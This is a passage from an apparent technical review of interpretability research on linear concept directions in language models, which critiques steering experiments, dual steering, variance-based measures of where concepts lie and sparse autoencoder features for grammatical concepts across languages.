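*Queen* replaces *king* as intended. But the prompt is favourable, since both forms of *queen* were in the top five before the intervention. As the strength grows, the top five also fills up with female words that suit the prompt less well. At a high enough strength, the top token would be whichever one has the largest dot product with λ̄, regardless of the prompt.

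Results for two other prompts are weaker. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top token at full strength was *woman*, with *queen* second. At a strength of 0.2, the top token was *her*, which Park and colleagues count as reflecting the concept. But *her* already ranked fourth before the intervention, and the pronoun would be ungrammatical after "a", so the token was probably the first piece of *hereditary*. If so, the gender direction promoted the start of *hereditary* because those three letters also spell a female pronoun.

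The experiment covers one model, one four-word set and one predicted token per prompt. For several prompts, such as "A male sovereign who reigns over a kingdom is a", *queen* is the wrong completion. Making the model predict it anyway shows that the vector is strong, but a useful intervention would more often have to produce a sentence that still makes sense.

### Log-odds, probabilities and generated text

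The log-odds of two words can move exactly as planned while most of the probability goes to a third word. Suppose a model gives probability only to *father*, *friend* and *mother* after "He is my", and each unit of strength lowers the score of *father* by 2, raises the score of *mother* by 2 and leaves the score of *friend* unchanged.

| Strength | *father* | *friend* | *mother* | Log-odds, *mother* over *father* |
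|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | −6.8 |
| 1 | 53% | 43% | 3% | −2.8 |
| 2 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 20% | 80% | 5.2 |

The log-odds rise in equal steps, but partway through, *friend* becomes the most likely word. The added vector has no effect on the score of *friend*, but the score of *father* falls below it before the score of *mother* rises above it. Something similar happened in LLaMA-2 with the prompt "The prince matured and eventually became the". At a strength of 0.2, the top token was *em*, which begins *emperor* and could also begin *empress*. *King* had dropped to fourth place, and *queen* was fifth.

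In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues criticise the earlier experiment on these grounds and measure probabilities instead. In one of their examples, Gemma-3-4B is given a text that ends "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". While ordinary addition was moving the prediction from *maintain* towards *maintains*, it gave a large share of the probability to the unrelated word *to*.

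Their remedy, which they call dual steering, works on the average unembedding vector, with each token weighted by its current probability. Instead of adding the concept direction β to the context vector, they move this average along β. A small step Δλ in the context vector then has to satisfy

Cov(γ | λ) Δλ = ε β

where ε is the step size and Cov(γ | λ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the model's current predictions. Solving for Δλ multiplies β by an inverse covariance matrix, as in λ̄ = Σ⁻¹γ̄. The difference is that Σ gives all tokens equal weight and never changes, while this matrix depends on the text and has to be recomputed at every step.

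The equation has no solution when the model is almost certain. For example, if only *father* and *uncle* have any probability, the covariance matrix contains no variation in gender. The researchers therefore add a small constant to its diagonal, which first spreads the probability over more tokens.

Dual steering provably reaches a given level of the concept with the least change to everything else, assuming a perfect probe and probabilities that split cleanly into a part for the concept and a part for the rest. In the experiments, dual steering and the method it was compared with both brought the target concept's probability close to 1, but dual steering kept the other probabilities and their ranking more stable.

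Ordinary addition did better when β was the average difference between two groups of context vectors. For several concepts, it then kept the total probability of the listed word pairs steady, though the ranking of other tokens could still change a lot. This fits the distinction between the two kinds of direction, since a difference between context vectors can be added to a context directly, while a probe or a word difference has to be converted first.

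Marinov and colleagues added converted language directions in their three models, at strengths from 0 to 1. The log-odds of the target words shifted steadily in the expected direction, but control over the generated text was limited and depended heavily on the context and on how the tokenizer split the words. Marinov and colleagues plot the shifts but report no success rate for the generated text.

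The steady shifts are expected, because the change in log-odds is proportional to the strength for any pair of tokens. Generating text is harder because the vector acts on one prediction at a time. If the intervention replaces *house* with *maison* in an English sentence, the model computes its next context vector from a sentence that is still almost entirely English. If the French word spans several tokens, the model also has to predict the remaining ones correctly. Marinov and colleagues conclude that reliable control would have to deal with both problems.

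### What the theory covers

The log-odds identity holds only after the last layer, because a vector from an earlier layer still passes through the remaining ones, which can rotate it, rescale it or overwrite parts of it. Park and colleagues leave the earlier layers to later work.

*Concept Component Analysis* derives linearity differently but has the same limitation. It proves that, under certain conditions, the vector from which a model predicts the next token is approximately a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of concepts, plus a constant. One condition is that the text almost completely determines the value of every concept. "Long live the" does not meet this condition, because the monarch could be a king or a queen.

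### Directions from internal activations

Acharya and colleagues computed directions for the 27 concepts from the internal vectors of 17 models, then compared them with the vocabulary's unembedding vectors, which vary a lot along some dimensions and very little along others. The researchers sorted these dimensions from most to least variable and added up the squared components of each concept direction in that order until the sum reached half of the direction's squared length. They then recorded what share of the vocabulary's total variance those dimensions accounted for.

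For example, suppose four dimensions hold 70%, 20%, 7% and 3% of the variance. A direction mainly along the first scores 0.70, and one mainly along the last scores 1.00. A direction with equal components along all four scores 0.90, because it reaches the halfway point at the second dimension and the first two dimensions hold 90% of the variance. Scores must be compared with those of random directions, since even a direction that is spread evenly across the dimensions scores high.

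| Model | Concept directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.000 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.000 | 0.783 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.927 | 0.849 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.908 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.738 | 0.748 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.620 | 0.736 |
| Average of all 17 | 0.926 | 0.758 |

In 14 of the 17 models, the concept directions lay further towards the low-variance dimensions than random directions did. The two Llama 3.2 models showed no real difference, and OLMoE showed the opposite.

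Acharya and colleagues nevertheless report the effect for all 17 models, based on a second measure, the Gini deviation. They plot the cumulative share of a direction's squared length against the cumulative share of variance and take the area between this curve and the diagonal, counted as negative if the curve lies below. The Gini deviation was negative in every model, averaging −0.282. But random directions also give negative values, from −0.16 to −0.21 in the nine Qwen models, so a negative value alone is not evidence of the effect. OLMoE's value of −0.076 is closer to zero than any of these random values.

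For four models, the researchers also computed directions from the unembedding vectors of the pairs in which both words were single tokens. As a control, they used 1,000 random token pairs from the same vocabulary. The table gives the Gini deviations.

| Model | Concepts, internal vectors | Concepts, unembedding vectors | Random token pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.356 | +0.046 | −0.095 |
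| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.140 | +0.103 | −0.124 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.389 | +0.073 | −0.117 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.436 | +0.056 | −0.071 |

The unembedding directions lean towards the high-variance dimensions, while the internal directions and the random pairs lean the other way. The difference between the unembedding directions and the random pairs was significant in all four models (p < 0.0001).

The random pairs are slightly negative, probably because the vocabulary's vectors were not centred on zero. Their average then adds to the measured variance, but it cancels when one token's vector is subtracted from another's. With centred vectors, random differences should lie close to the diagonal.

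Random tokens are also a loose control, as they were in the leave-one-out test, because they include rare tokens and fragments, while the concept pairs are whole and mostly common words. Frequency is prominent in the most variable dimensions, so a list like English⇒French would lean towards those dimensions for that reason alone. Random pairs matched to the concept pairs in frequency would be a more convincing control.

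Acharya and colleagues suggest that models place concepts along the vocabulary's main dimensions, where they influence predictions most, and rotate them into lower-variance dimensions during processing. These internal vectors come from the final layer, where a simpler explanation is possible. The conversion λ̄ = Σ⁻¹γ̄ divides each component of a word direction by the variance in that dimension. If a word direction has 80% of its squared length in a dimension with variance 9 and 20% in one with variance 1, the converted direction has about 95% of its squared length in the low-variance dimension. The theory of the last layer therefore predicts roughly this contrast without any rotation.

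The match is imperfect because the researchers gave the models single words without context. The vector a model produces after reading *queen* reflects what might follow *queen*, not whether *queen* will be the next word. Comparing each internal direction with the converted word direction for the same concept would show how much of the contrast the formula explains.

### Checking for an artifact of subtraction

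Internal directions could end up in low-variance dimensions because subtracting the vectors of a word pair cancels the large components they share. Subtraction doesn't always have this effect, since the unembedding directions are also computed by subtraction and tend toward high-variance dimensions, but it could still explain the result for internal vectors.

Acharya and colleagues tested this with two methods that involve no subtraction. One used sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a small number of active features, each with its own direction. For every concept, the researchers picked the features whose activity differed most between the two words of a pair. With five features per concept, the average Gini deviations were −0.240 for Gemma-2-2B, −0.276 for Gemma-2-9B and −0.193 for Llama-3.1-8B. When they used only the top feature per concept in Gemma-2-2B,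 five of the 27 concepts shared the same feature, but leaving out the repeated features made the average slightly more negative.

The other method used linear probes, which gave deviations of −0.167 for Llama-3.2-3B and −0.185 for Qwen2.5-3B. The Qwen2.5-3B result is only slightly more negative than the average for random directions in that model, −0.175. The autoencoder features are better evidence against an artifact, at least for Gemma-2-2B, where nearly all the concepts fell below the band for random directions.

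Acharya and colleagues then tested how a concept direction's position affects steering. They split each direction into the part along the 10% most variable dimensions, the part along the 10% least variable dimensions and the rest. They added the first two parts separately at four layers and measured perplexity, which rises when a model predicts text worse.

| Model | Strength | High-variance part | Low-variance part |
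|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | +4.8% | +1.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | +4.6% | +2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | +383% | +223% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | +11% | +13% |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | +18,000% | +59,000% |

The low-variance part did less damage in Gemma and the two Llama models, but not in Qwen2.5-3B or Mistral-7B. The researchers chose the strengths after seeing the full results, and a model whose perplexity has risen by 223% is already badly disrupted. Less damage is also an advantage only if the low-variance part still changes the concept, and their tables give figures only for the damage.

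The researchers suspected that the high-variance dimensions carry grammar. In six of eight models, probes trained to identify parts of speech did slightly better on those dimensions than on other dimensions, for example 55.4% against 50.6% in Gemma-2-2B. Both Qwen 2.5 models showed the reverse. Probes with access to all dimensions reached 78% to 86%, so grammatical information is spread widely.

Some of the autoencoder features come from earlier layers, but the main comparison uses only the last layer, so it is unknown where in the network the contrast first appears.

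### Pairs placed in sentences

Testing word pairs within sentences is closer to how a model normally works. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) builds such pairs for gender, number and tense in English, French and German, and for number and tense in Turkish. Each pair is two sentence openings that call for different next words.

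| Concept | Language | First opening and next word | Second opening and next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | English | When Sam was at the park, *he* | When Sarah was at the park, *she* |
| Number | English | The scientist *discovers* | The scientists *discover* |
| Number | German | Der Schauspieler *ist* | Die Schauspieler *sind* |
| Tense | French | Louis marche parce qu'il *est* | Louis marchait parce qu'il *était* |

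Sentences solve several problems of word lists. They show which sense of a word is meant, and their openings can include words that are split into several tokens, like *princess*. The English number pairs also help to separate number from spelling, because the verb loses its *-s* when the subject is plural, so a direction that only tracked the final letter of the next word would point the wrong way.

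The pairs also differ in ways other than the intended concept. *Sam* and *Sarah* differ in frequency and associations as well as gender, and *Sam* can be a woman's name. In French, *le docteur* and *les docteurs* differ in both article and noun. In German, *der Schauspieler* ("the actor") and *die Schauspieler* ("the actors") differ only in the article. But *die* is also the article for feminine singular nouns, so a direction for grammatical number estimated from masculine German nouns could partly represent gender.

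Brinkmann and colleagues trained probes for grammatical concepts on annotated text in 23 languages instead of computing directions from these pairs. The probes used vectors from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. The researchers then used sparse autoencoders to find the 32 features that most influenced each probe. Up to half of these were the same across languages. Removing every feature that at least two languages shared lowered the accuracy of the Llama probes to 61%, and removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%.

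Features for different concepts also overlapped, by 13.9% on average but by 40.6% for masculine gender and singular number. The researchers point out that many words, such as French *il*, express both. Word lists have the same problem, because *he* and *she* differ in gender but are both singular, and English uses *they* as the plural of both.

The researchers used the sentence pairs to test whether changing a single feature could change what the model writes. While the model translated a sentence, they set one feature to a multiple of its highest normal value at each new token. They used 64 sentences for each setting and counted a success when a probe classified the finished translation as having the opposite value, such as past instead of present. Changing one feature was often enough, though not for every concept, and it rarely changed grammatical concepts other than the target.

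The intervention changed generated text more successfully here than in the multilingual experiment of Marinov and colleagues. It came earlier in the network, so later layers could still adapt to it, and the features came from running text instead of word pairs. The success rates warrant some caution, because the researchers judged the translations with the same probes that had helped them find the features. They also had to tune the intervention's strength for each concept and language, and some outputs were degenerate. Because the original sentences were neither natural nor varied, the researchers repeated the interventions on a standard translation dataset, but only for selected examples.

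For Gemma-3-4B, Park and colleagues used passages from the web instead of artificial sentences, grouped by the verb form the model predicted next. Nobody had to write matching sentences, but the passages in the two groups are not matched. A base verb often follows *to*, while a third-person verb needs a singular subject, so the direction includes the difference between those contexts. Adding the direction to a passage that calls for a base verb also gives odd results. In the sentence about taxpayers, for example, a successful intervention produces "to build and maintains".

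If the theory is right, this difference between groups of contexts should point the same way as Σ⁻¹ times the word-pair direction for the same concept. None of these studies compares the two. Gemma-3-4B would be a convenient model to start with, since Park and colleagues already have the grouped passages and a list of token pairs for it.
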